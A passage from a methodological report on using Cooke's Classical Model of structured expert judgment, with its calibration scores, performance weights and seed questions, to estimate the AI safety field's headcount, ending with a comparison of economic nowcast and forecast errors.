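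An expert's information score measures how concentrated their probability is, which is not quite the same as how narrow their range is. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate a score of 1.14 for an expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 40, 50 and 60, and 1.15 for one whose quantiles are 15, 17 and 75. The second expert's 90% range is three times as wide, but it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the other experts' answers, because one extreme answer stretches the plausible range and makes everyone else look more precise. If answers to a question differ by a factor of more than about 10,000, analysts usually calculate the score on a logarithmic scale.

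### Weights and the cut-off

An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy multiplied by their average information score on the seed questions. Suppose expert A has a statistical accuracy of 0.68 and an average information score of 0.5, while expert B has a statistical accuracy of 0.0011 and an average information score of 1.0. A's product is 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, and B's is 0.0011 × 1.0 = 0.0011. B therefore receives about 0.3% of the total weight, even though B's information score is twice A's.

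To match A, B would need to be about 620 times as informative. Hanea and Nane found a much smaller spread among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, whose information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, a factor of about 15. Cooke intends accuracy to dominate in this way, and information mainly to separate experts with similar calibration.

A common variant replaces the average information score with the expert's information score on the question being answered. Experts who know little about a topic can then lower their own weight on it by giving a wide range. The variant would raise B's weight on the headcount question from 0.3% to 0.4%.

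The Classical Model also has a cut-off, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below it get no weight. The theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't fix its level. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) credits the statistician Simon French with what became the standard way to choose it. The analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off and builds the resulting pool. Each pool gives a distribution for every seed, so the analyst can score it like another expert, and keeps the pool with the highest product of accuracy and information. With A and B there are only two candidates, A alone and the two together. Some practitioners instead set the cut-off low enough for everyone to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well.

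An analyst could skip the individual scores and search for the weights that give the best pool. Cooke reports that on real data such weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. Experts would have trouble accepting them, and might skew their answers to get the result they want. Even the standard method scores the pool on the same seed questions it uses to set the weights, so separate evidence is needed to show whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions.

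### Pooling the two headcounts

The table compares linear pools of A's and B's answers with a different method, which averages their quantiles:

| Method | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| B alone | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 42 | 104 | 138 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 40 | 60 | 103 |
| Average of the quantiles | 75 | 90 | 120 |

With equal weights the median is 104, which neither expert finds likely. A gives only a 5% chance to anything above 100, and B gives 5% to anything below 110. The pool describes two separate possibilities, a team of about 60 and a team of about 120, and publishing only the median hides this because it falls between them.

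With performance weights, the pooled answer is almost the same as A's. B's weight of 0.3% still raises the upper limit from 100 to 103, because small weights have their largest effect in the tails. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *More on averaging quantiles* gives a course example with a larger effect. One expert puts the probability that a dike fails between 2% and 10%, and another puts it at around 85%. With a weight of only 10% on the second expert, the pool's upper limit is still 86%.

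### Why averaging quantiles gives narrower ranges

The last row of the table averages the two 5% quantiles, the two medians and the two 95% quantiles. Averaging quantiles is easier than pooling and requires no assumption about how probability is spread between them. Many researchers combine forecasts this way, as does the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. But the resulting range, 75 to 120, misses the true figure of 55, while the equally weighted pool's range contains it.

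A's 90% range is 60 people wide and B's is 30, so the averaged range is 45 wide. The distance between the two experts' ranges does not affect this width. If each of B's numbers had been 1,000 higher, the averaged range would run from 575 to 620, which is still 45 people wide but far from either expert's range. A linear pool would have been very wide, which fairly describes what the analyst knows after hearing two such different answers.

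Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reproduce a short proof of what happens to the densities, meaning the amount of probability per unit of headcount. For any probability *r*, the averaged quantile is

*H*⁻¹(*r*) = ½ (*F*⁻¹(*r*) + *G*⁻¹(*r*))

where *F*⁻¹ and *G*⁻¹ give the two experts' quantiles. The slope of a quantile curve is 1 divided by the density, so differentiating both sides gives

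1 ÷ *h* = ½ (1 ÷ *f* + 1 ÷ *g*)

This makes *h* the harmonic mean of the experts' densities, taken at matching quantiles rather than at the same headcount. A's density at 60 is paired with B's density at 120 because both are medians, so the gap between the experts disappears.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the variance of an equally weighted pool equals the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. The quantile average has a variance no larger than the average of the experts' variances, so it ignores disagreement between experts and can produce a distribution narrower than the typical expert's.

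Colson and Cooke report that among 33 Classical Model studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, quantile averages failed a 5% test of statistical accuracy in 18 and a 0.1% test in nine. Cooke later extended the comparison to 49 studies. Quantile averages failed the 5% test in 28 of them, performance-weighted pools in three and equally weighted pools in two. The performance-weighted pools had the advantage of being tested on the same seed questions used to set their weights, but the equally weighted pools did just as well without it. Quantile averages were about twice as informative as the equally weighted pools, but their narrower ranges often missed the true values.

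There is a respectable case for averaging experts' quantiles instead of their probabilities. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that with simple averages, both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. It also shows that the shape of the quantile average can make it the better forecast even when the average of probabilities is already overconfident. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, by Yu, Taylor and Meng, notes that a linear pool, which averages probabilities, can be too spread out and that either method can perform better. A linear pool adds the experts' disagreement to their individual uncertainty, so if every expert's range is already wide enough, the combined range is too wide. But experts who estimate headcounts usually give ranges that are far too narrow, so an analyst of AI safety capacity should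 pool probabilities.

### Seeds that share a cause

Converting *T* to a p-value assumes that the seed questions are independent, but ten facts about one field in one year may not be.

If an expert saw the first few truths fall outside their ranges and widened the rest, the later answers would depend on the earlier results. Cooke defends the independence assumption by arguing that the client wants experts who don't need to learn during the exercise, so independence is something to demand of a good expert rather than a claim about the world. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of learning, but an expert who learns nothing during the exercise can still miss several seeds for the same reason.

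*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows how much this matters. Calleo simulated experts who were perfectly calibrated on every individual question, but whose seed questions shared a common driver, so the true values tended to be high or low together. The table gives the share of these experts whose statistical accuracy fell below 0.05. If the score worked as intended, that share would be about 5%.

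| Seeds | Independent seeds | Strongly dependent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% |

Adding seeds makes the problem worse, because the formula counts each one as new evidence, even though it mostly repeats the previous one. The 68% figure is a worst case. The 45 published studies that Calleo examined had between 7 and 21 seeds, with a median of 10, so a figure nearer 14% is more relevant to most panels. Even that figure applies only if their seeds are as strongly dependent as the simulated ones.

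Calleo also calculates how many independent seeds a dependent set is worth. If every pair of seeds has a residual correlation of at least ρ, meaning the correlation that remains after allowing for what the expert knows, then *N* seeds are worth at most

*N* ÷ (1 + 0.27 × (*N* − 1) × ρ)

This formula has the same form as the one for a panel of language models with shared errors. The factor of 0.27 makes the effect of correlation smaller here, because sorting truths into four bins hides part of the dependence. With a correlation of 0.25, ten seeds are worth at most about six independent ones, 20 at most about nine, and 100 at most about 13. Adding more seeds never raises this above about 15.

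The simplest correction divides *T* by the number of actual seeds per effective seed. Suppose A and B's ten seeds amounted to only five effective seeds. A's *T* falls to 0.75 and B's to 8.0, so A's accuracy score rises from 0.68 to 0.86 and B's from 0.001 to 0.045. This raises B's weight from 0.3% to 10%. The pooled quantiles for the headcount change from 40, 60 and 103 to 40, 64 and 128. The assumption about the seeds therefore raises the upper limit by 25 people, even though the experts' answers have not changed.

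Results from real studies are also sensitive to the effective number of seed questions. When Calleo assumed that this number was half the actual number in each of the 45 studies, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75% to 53%, and more than 5% of the total weight shifted between experts in 44% of the studies. The expert with the most weight changed in only 9% of the studies.

Finding out how dependent the seeds are is much harder. Calleo tried to estimate this for three studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth, whose seeds mostly asked for similar quantities in several regions and periods. The 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to roughly 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. Other reasonable assumptions gave 8 to 15 for political violence and similar spreads for the other two. The political violence panel, where all 15 experts had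 scored below 0.001, still scored too low after the correction. In the oil study, the correction raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107.

Better statistics will not remove all of this uncertainty. When nearly all the true values fall above the experts' medians, the cause may be an event no one could have foreseen or a bias all the experts share, and the answers look identical in both cases. Past data on how the same quantities moved together could help distinguish the two causes.

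Correcting the scores doesn't necessarily improve the pooled estimate. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the ordinary ones or slightly worse, because the ordinary score penalized every expert too much but penalized the weaker experts most. The correction matters most when someone uses the score to judge a particular expert.

### Choosing seeds for AI safety

AI safety is especially prone to this problem. An analyst choosing seed questions would naturally ask about the number of safety papers at the next big conference, the number of fellows in the next MATS cohort, Coefficient Giving's total grants this year and the staff count at a government institute. All of these rise when the field grows faster than expected. Funders expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and an expert who hadn't heard about the new money could easily have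 guessed too low on all of these questions.

Suppose such an expert is well calibrated in general, but the surprise pushes the true values upward, so that 0, 2, 5 and 3 of the ten fall in the expert's four intervals, from lowest to highest. The calibration score is then 0.036. This looks like strong evidence of poor calibration, but it comes from being wrong about one thing. Conversely, an expert who always believes the field is booming would score very well in a boom year and receive most of the weight.

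The usual advice on choosing seeds makes it harder to avoid seeds that move together. Hanea and Nane rank seeds by how closely they resemble the target questions. The best are predictions from the same subject, such as a figure from an official report due next month, and the last resort is a past figure from a neighbouring subject. They also want seeds to have the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. This advice is sensible, but it makes other measures of the safety field in December the ideal seeds for a headcount of the field in that month, and those measures are the most likely to move together.

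The analyst can reduce the problem by including quantities that don't simply follow growth, such as ratios. The largest funder's share of all safety grants could rise or fall in a boom, and so could the average number of authors on a safety paper or the share of a company's research compute that goes to safety. Unpublished figures from different past years also help, such as one institute's payroll in 2019 and another's in 2023, because one surprise is unlikely to have affected both. Hanea and Nane recommend diverse seeds in general, and at least 15 rather than the traditional eight to ten, provided there are no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day.

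Calleo suggests recording what each seed measures, where and when, so that others can later estimate the dependence between seeds, and reporting the effective number of seeds beside the actual number. The standard software already has a setting, called calibration power, that does the same thing as the simple correction. Cooke once suggested lowering it when all the experts score very badly, so that an expert who does slightly better than the rest doesn't get all the weight. Hanea and Nane think the evidence since then favours equal weights in such cases, and advise using the setting only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. Calleo worries that an analyst who is free to choose the setting could tune it to get a desired result. Publishing an estimate of the dependence, along with the reasons for it, would leave less room for that.

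### Does the score reward honesty?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each variable. A proper scoring rule does this for every answer, but the Classical Model's calibration score doesn't, because it depends only on the final counts in the four bins.

Suppose an expert learns the true answers to the first nine questions before answering the tenth, and sees that 0, 5, 4 and 0 of them fell in the four bins, from lowest to highest. An honest tenth answer will probably put the truth in one of the middle bins, for a score of 0.55 if it lands above the median and 0.47 if it lands below. If the truth lands above the 95% quantile, the score is 0.68. The expert therefore gets the best score by giving a range that is certain to be too low. A properly run study prevents this by having experts answer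 every question before they see any truths. An analyst whose seed questions come from monthly disclosures by AI companies would have to collect all the answers before the first disclosure.

Cooke replies in part that rules that are proper for single answers have a serious flaw of their own when the analyst adds up the scores. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of an expert who assigns a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 tosses of a coin. Under the familiar proper rules, each toss earns the same score whether it lands heads or tails. The total is therefore the same for 50 heads as for 100 heads, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin.

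Cooke's 2008 reply to Clemen gives another example, with two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. The first forecaster's probabilities are perfectly accurate, so that, for example, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance and on 15% of those given 15%. With the second, it never rains when the stated chance is 45% or less and always rains when the chance is 55% or more. The second forecaster gets the better score under a standard proper rule, 0.835 against 0.665, despite having inaccurate probabilities.

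This example is less damaging than Cooke suggests. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the forecaster who always ends up on the right side of 50%, and the proper scoring rule also gives that forecaster the better score. The example does show that accurate probabilities and useful forecasts are different goals. The Classical Model is designed for accurate probabilities, which makes sense when the analyst mainly wants to know how uncertain a headcount is.

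Proper rules can also depend on the units. The penalty described earlier, which increases with the width of a range and the distance by which it misses, works well for one headcount. Adding it to the penalty for a budget question would mean adding people to dollars, and the dollar figure would dominate the total. The Classical Model avoids this by counting how many true values fall in each bin of an expert's estimates. The choice of measure still matters. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures, including the chi-square test, on 6,864 expert estimates and found that they behave differently.

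The other part of the reply is a theorem that, with enough independent seeds, experts maximize their expected weight if and only if they state probabilities that match their true beliefs. As the number of seeds grows, the shares of truths in the bins converge to what an honest expert believes they will be. If the expert states other probabilities, the sum in the formula stays above some fixed positive number, so *T* grows with *N* and the expected score falls to zero. If the expert is honest, *T* still follows the chi-square distribution, and with a low cut-off the expected score stays near one-half. The information score can't make up the difference if it is bounded.

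An expert who expects 1,000 independent seeds has nothing to gain from misreporting, but the theorem doesn't cover an expert who answers ten, and seeds that share a cause weaken it further. Calleo notes that if every pair of seeds keeps some minimum correlation, the shares don't converge to the right values, however many seeds there are. A panel scored on the growth of AI safety in a single year would therefore never reach the long-run convergence that Cooke's reply depends on.

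## What seed-question studies have found

A real panel usually answers about ten seed questions, and only experience can show whether weights based on so few answers improve an estimate. Analysts have tried such weights on dozens of panels, though none of the panels described here was about AI safety.

### How well experts know their own fields

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collects the 45 panels that analysts had run by 2006. The 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions for quantities as different as the spread of radioactive particles, dam failures and Dutch office rents. These early studies vary a lot in design, with between 5 and 55 seeds each. Colson and Cooke later analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were more uniform, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each.

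In the later studies, only 87 of 320 experts (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001, which a perfectly calibrated expert would do roughly once in 10,000 attempts. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that after the collection grew, nearly the same share scored above 0.05, at 133 of 516 experts (26%).

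Seed questions whose answers share a cause may explain some of these low scores. But the experts were established specialists answering questions about their own subjects, so an analyst should expect many members of an AI safety panel to be overconfident too.

Pooling helps a great deal. None of the equally weighted pools in the 33 studies scored below 0.04. In the Great Lakes study, individual scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Colson and Cooke report that the equally weighted pool scored 0.044 and the performance-weighted pool scored 0.93. The performance-weighted pool gave weight to only two of the nine experts. Both pools gave similar medians for the damage from invasive species, but the equally weighted pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

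In the older collection, the performance-weighted pool had or tied for the best product of accuracy and information in 42 of 45 panels. In 15 of these, one expert received all the weight. The analysts scored each pool on the same seeds that had set its weights, so these results are not decisive.

### Testing the weights on new questions

The fairest test would be to wait for the answers to the target questions, but they rarely arrive. Colson and Cooke found that researchers had later observed the targets in only two of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones. The dispute has therefore been about how to hold back some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and score the pool on the ones held back.

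In 2008, Clemen tested the Classical Model by holding back one seed question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about 21% of the time, so the result doesn't settle which is better. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies in 2008 and found a significant advantage for performance weights. A year later they applied it to 40 studies and found no significant advantage. Colson and Cooke point out large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's 2008 results and the original studies.

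Cooke argues in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013) that holding back one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so weights proportional to the likelihood each gave the results are equal, and the pool gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is held back, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. A held-back head likewise gets only 32%. Over all ten tosses, the weighted pool gives the results about 1% of the likelihood that equal weights do, even though the two should be the same.

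The bias is real, so Clemen's result can't show that performance weights don't work. But the example also shows how much a single answer can move the weights. The same thing happened in a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, which had 23 seeds. One expert had 23% of the weight when the analysts used all the seeds, but anywhere from 0% to 59% when Cooke removed a single seed, depending on which one he removed.

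Eggstaff and colleagues divided the seeds in every possible way into one set for calculating the weights and another for testing them. Ten seeds can be divided in 1,022 ways. Performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Some of the 62 were parts of one long study with the same experts, so they aren't independent. Colson and Cooke removed those, along with studies that were also in their own collection, and performance weights did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

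For their own 33 studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%. They multiplied accuracy by information, averaged the result over all such divisions of the seeds, and compared the two pools. Performance weights won in 26 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. When only 20% of the seeds set the weights, performance weights won in 19 studies, which could easily be chance. A plausible reason is that the method needs enough questions to tell the experts apart.

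The latest version of this analysis, by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Most of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, who have published the data. Cooke and colleagues also cite separate work by Wilson, and by Wilson and Farrow, which found that equal weights did worse in the pre-2006 panels.

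### Calibration or narrower ranges

Performance weights score higher than equal weights on the product of statistical accuracy and information because they are more informative, even though they are less accurate. In the 49 studies, their average statistical accuracy on held-back seeds was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide.

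P-values are hard to interpret, but they can be converted into miss rates. A study with ten seeds leaves two for the test. On two independent questions, a perfectly calibrated pool would score 0.56 on average, a pool whose 90% ranges miss 12% of the time would score 0.54, and one whose ranges miss 25% of the time would score 0.44. So equal weights come close to perfect calibration, while performance weights produce ranges that miss perhaps a quarter of the time. The conversion is rough because some studies had more seeds and because medians that are too high or too low also reduce the score.

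A user who cares only about calibration should therefore choose equal weights. Cooke and Goossens see "no scientific objection" to equal weights as long as the resulting pool is acceptably calibrated. Such a user still needs seeds to check that condition, because it isn't always met. In seven of the 45 older panels, the equally weighted pool scored 0.05 or less. On one panel about particles settling on dry surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values fell above the pool's medians, and the pool scored 0.001.

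Most users also want a range narrow enough to act on. Whether performance weights suit them depends on how bad a miss is for them. The combined index weighs misses against width fairly arbitrarily, since doubling the information makes up for halving the p-value. The penalty from the earlier headcount example (one point per person of width, 20 per person by which the range misses) weighs them differently. Suppose equal weights give a range 1,200 people wide that misses 12% of the time, and performance weights give one 600 wide that misses 25% of the time. If both miss by the same average distance, performance weights do better when that distance is less than about 230 people. In a field of around a thousand people, the average miss could be smaller or larger than that, so either method could do better.

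Performance weighting also depends on having at least one statistically accurate expert. In the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was the best predictor of how well performance weights did, while the number of experts and the number of seeds made no visible difference. In a San Diego study of surgical procedures, the best expert scored only 0.03 for statistical accuracy, and performance weights did worse than equal weights however the seeds were divided. An analyst can check the panel's top statistical accuracy score before choosing how to weight the experts.

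Success across many studies doesn't guarantee that the weights in any one study are reliable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the test supports the method of weighting but not a specific weighted pool.

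### The error of a single number

Quantiles are useful even when a headcount needs only one number, partly because the usual shortcut of averaging the experts' best guesses works badly. In a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the U.S. public health agency, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

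Cooke and colleagues compared ways of combining experts' estimates across all 49 studies, using the equally weighted average of the experts' medians as the baseline. In their 2019 draft, weighting the medians by performance gave estimates 43% closer to the truth than the baseline. Taking the median of the experts' pooled distributions gave estimates 29% closer with equal weights and 58% closer with performance weights. In the published version, the two pooling figures rose to 46% and 65%.

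The 65% means that the baseline's error was 1.65 times as large, so the error fell by 39%. Likewise, the 46% is a reduction of 32%, and the draft's 43% and 29% are reductions of 30% and 22%. In the published figures, performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% compared with an equally weighted pool. Most of the gain came from pooling distributions, which requires no seed questions.

The baseline is also weak. The published comparison of six methods doesn't include the median of the experts' medians, which would resist a few extreme guesses just as well and take no extra work. The performance weights were also scored on the same seeds used to set them, which gave them an advantage, although Eggstaff and colleagues found that performance-weighted medians were closer to the truth in 74% of their tests on held-back seeds.

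*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) gives a broader reason to avoid averaging best guesses. The errors in a large collection of expert forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Simulations show that averages of such numbers may never stabilize, however many experts the analyst adds. This is a serious risk for estimates of headcounts and budgets, which have no upper limit.

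### Whether good experts stay good

Performance weights make sense only if the differences between experts are more than luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, then scored the imaginary panel. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the real experts had been equally skilled, the real panels' scores would have looked like those of the shuffled panels.

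The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the middle of the shuffled results in 42 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. Shuffling spreads a good expert's answers across the panel, so hardly anyone scores well.

So some people are consistently better than their colleagues on the seed questions in a single study. That could reflect one correct belief rather than general skill, because an expert who is right about a cause that affects the answers to all the seed questions would also do better on this test.

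Ten seeds are also too few to rank the better experts. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% with ten. An expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time is hard to distinguish from a perfect one even with 50 seeds. Williams and colleagues cite a more pessimistic estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Seeds can identify people who are badly overconfident, but busy AI researchers will never answer enough of them to separate the good experts from the very good ones.

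The alternatives to seed questions look worse. Colson and Cooke describe a review by Burgman and colleagues of six expert panels, in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weighting experts by citations can produce pooled judgments with unacceptably low accuracy. This is a reason not to give extra weight to the best-known experts in AI safety. Citations would also favour academics over company staff, who may publish little of what they know.

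### Foodborne disease

A World Health Organization study of foodborne disease is one of the largest uses of this method, and its target questions resemble those about AI safety. The organizers wanted to know how much of the burden of diseases such as salmonella infection comes from food. Salmonella can also spread through water, animals or other people, and nobody records the route of every infection. No one can measure the current shares worldwide, just as no outsider can measure what share of an AI company's working time goes to safety.

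The study had 72 experts on 134 panels, so a typical expert must have served on several. This makes sense when nobody knows the whole subject. An AI safety study could likewise have separate panels for companies, universities and governments, with some people on more than one.

Colson and Cooke report that the experts in this study, who were questioned remotely, did worse than those in the 33 other studies, nearly all of which took place in person. The cause could be the remote interviews, the difficulty of the questions, or something about who took part. Colson and Cooke left the study out of their comparison of weights, which covers the other 33, because its panels shared members and so weren't independent.

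Remote interviews would be hard to avoid for AI safety because the experts live in San Francisco, London and Beijing. Video calls seem a reasonable compromise, since an analyst can still ask experts about their reasoning. Cooke and colleagues advise against simply sending out a questionnaire, which is how most surveys of AI researchers work.

### From seeds to targets

All the tests on held-back seeds measure whether skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions. The user of an estimate wants to know whether it carries over to the target questions, and there is little evidence that it does.

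The most relevant case is a study of office rents from the older collection. The 16 seeds were published rent indices for four Dutch cities, and the targets were the actual rents of properties that an investment firm managed. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered. Cooke and Goossens report that the analysts obtained the actual rents a year later and could then score the answers on both seeds and targets. On the seeds alone, the performance-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.33 and the equally weighted pool 0.056. When the 15 target rents were added, the performance-weighted pool's score rose to 0.82 and the equally weighted pool's fell to 0.005.

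In this study, skill on public figures did carry over to a firm's private ones. But the performance-weighted pool consisted of a single portfolio manager, so the study mostly shows that one person did well on both. Portfolio managers also know a lot about individual properties, so the result is weak evidence about outsiders who have never seen the private figures.

Seed questions can fail when they seem relevant but require knowledge the experts lack. In a study of space debris, the targets concerned the flow of debris over the next ten years, and the seeds were the numbers of tracked pieces that entered orbit in individual years from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly numbers and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Asking AI safety researchers for the number of safety papers in 2019 and then in 2020 might fail in the same way, because even researchers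 who know a lot about the field today would have to guess from the general trend.

Seed questions about past facts can also test the wrong kind of judgment. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel that answered seed questions about historic changes in food prices and target questions about prices after Britain left the European Union. A person may remember earlier price changes well and still misjudge an event with no close precedent.

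Figures that are about to be published, like the Great Lakes seeds, don't depend on memory in this way, and nobody can look them up. They suit a nowcast especially well if they describe the present. A forthcoming grant total for November 2026 is a closer match for a headcount in that month than a forecast for 2027, because the grant total and the headcount both already have true values.

Seed questions can ask about a different quantity from the target questions. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, asked eight experts how steel had moved through the U.S. economy in 2012 and weighted them by their answers to seed questions. The paper's example of a suitable seed is the share of the country's pig iron that Indiana consumed. Someone who can answer that probably understands the industry.

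General-knowledge questions are too far from experts' own fields to work as seed questions. Colson and Cooke warn against questions such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and their scores don't predict how well they perform in their own field. Apparently people need to know something about a subject to judge how much they don't know about it. If calibration were just a habit of giving wide enough ranges, it should show up on any subject, and an analyst could test it with a trivia quiz.

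Experts can be well calibrated without improving on a simple forecast. Traders who estimated the next day's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange were very well calibrated, but they predicted it no better than a simple historical average. For AI safety, an analyst should also forecast the answers to the same seed questions using last year's figure plus the usual growth, then compare that forecast's score with the experts' scores.

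### Candidate seeds for AI safety

Several figures from the AI safety field could serve as seeds, if the analyst fixes their definitions and dates in advance.

| Candidate seed | When the answer arrives | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants for one quarter, as its database shows them on a fixed date | On that date | Knowledge of funders | The database changes later |
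| Number of fellows in the next MATS cohort | When the cohort starts | Knowledge of training programs | Some experts may know already |
| Staff at the UK AI Security Institute on a fixed date | With an official report or a reply to a request for information | Knowledge of government work | The total may include people who don't work on safety |
| Safety papers at the next large machine-learning conference | When someone classifies the accepted papers | Knowledge of academic research | The answer depends on the classifier |
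| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in another week | If the company publishes it | Knowledge of company priorities | It covers only one company |
| FTEs that ten volunteer research groups record over one month | When the month ends | Ability to convert people into working time | The groups may be unusual |

The first four would be fairly easy to obtain, but most of them rise together when the field grows. The set therefore also needs ratios, such as the share of safety papers with an author in China.

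The last candidate requires the most work but would probably be the most useful, because it would test the judgment that a company headcount requires. Published team pages already show how many people belong to a group, but disagreements over headcounts are mostly about how much of their time counts as safety research. Ten groups could keep simple records of their time for a month and send them only to the analyst. Experts would see each group's public page and estimate its FTEs using the target question's definition.

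Some experts will already know the answer to a seed question because they run the program or sit on the grant committee. The analyst needs spare questions for them. If an expert skips two of ten seeds, the standard software scores everyone as if there had been only eight, so that all the scores have the same statistical power.

Finding and checking seeds also takes time. Most of the older studies took one to three person-months in total. Cooke and Goossens advise keeping an interview to half a day at most, and say fatigue sets in after two hours. Fifteen seeds and a dozen targets would probably fit, but the 50 estimates per expert in the ransomware study would not.

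### Public seeds and private targets

Almost all the easy seed questions have answers that are public or soon will be, while the most important missing numbers are inside companies. A grantmaker may know every large donation but have no idea how many people work on safety at OpenAI. An OpenAI engineer who never thinks about grants may know the company's safety teams well.

Suppose the grantmaker scores 0.68 for statistical accuracy on ten public seed questions, the engineer scores 0.001, and their information scores are equal. Performance weighting would then give the engineer about 0.15% of the weight on every question, including the one about OpenAI. Adjusting the weights for how narrow each answer is would hardly change this.

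The engineer's low score is still informative. A careful person who knew nothing about grants would have given very wide ranges, and the engineer evidently didn't. The engineer may be equally overconfident about teams in another building, which is a reason to ask how they know each number rather than ignore the answer. Separate seed questions for each subject would be better, because questions about grants would then affect only the weights for money.

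To test experts on the companies, the analyst needs seed questions about facts from inside a company. The answers don't have to be public, as long as the analyst knows them and the experts don't. A company could confidentially provide the size of its security team, the number of contractors on a project and the share of compute that went to safety in a past week. Former employees could answer questions about a period after they left.

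A company willing to do this could just as easily reveal its safety headcount, so its figures would be most useful for estimating other companies. For example, experts who judged Anthropic's internal numbers well could get more weight when they estimate OpenAI's. This assumes that skill carries over from one company to another. That is plausible for someone who knows how such companies organize research, but doubtful for someone who merely has friends at Anthropic. The closest evidence is the Dutch rents, which come from one panel.

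Until such seeds exist, an analyst should give equal weight to each expert who has real access to a company, and use the public seeds to check the pool rather than to rank its members. If the pool's 90% ranges miss four of ten public figures, its range for OpenAI's safety headcount is probably too narrow. If they miss only one, that is weak evidence that the experts make their ranges wide enough, but it doesn't show that any of them knows how many people OpenAI employs on safety.

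## How estimates of the present compare with forecasts

People who can show that their estimates are accurate have usually built that record by forecasting. Unless both tasks require the same skill, that record is not evidence that they can accurately estimate a current headcount. Economists have compared estimates of the present with forecasts for decades, because they estimate the state of the economy every quarter and then see an official figure.

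### Errors by horizon in economics

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks private economists each quarter about the current quarter and the next four. The current-quarter answers are close to nowcasts, though about half the quarter remains when the economists reply. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, measured the errors from 1985 to 2007 (from 1993 for interest rates). The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, which is a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses.

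| Quantity | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (annual rate) | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Inflation (GDP prices) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
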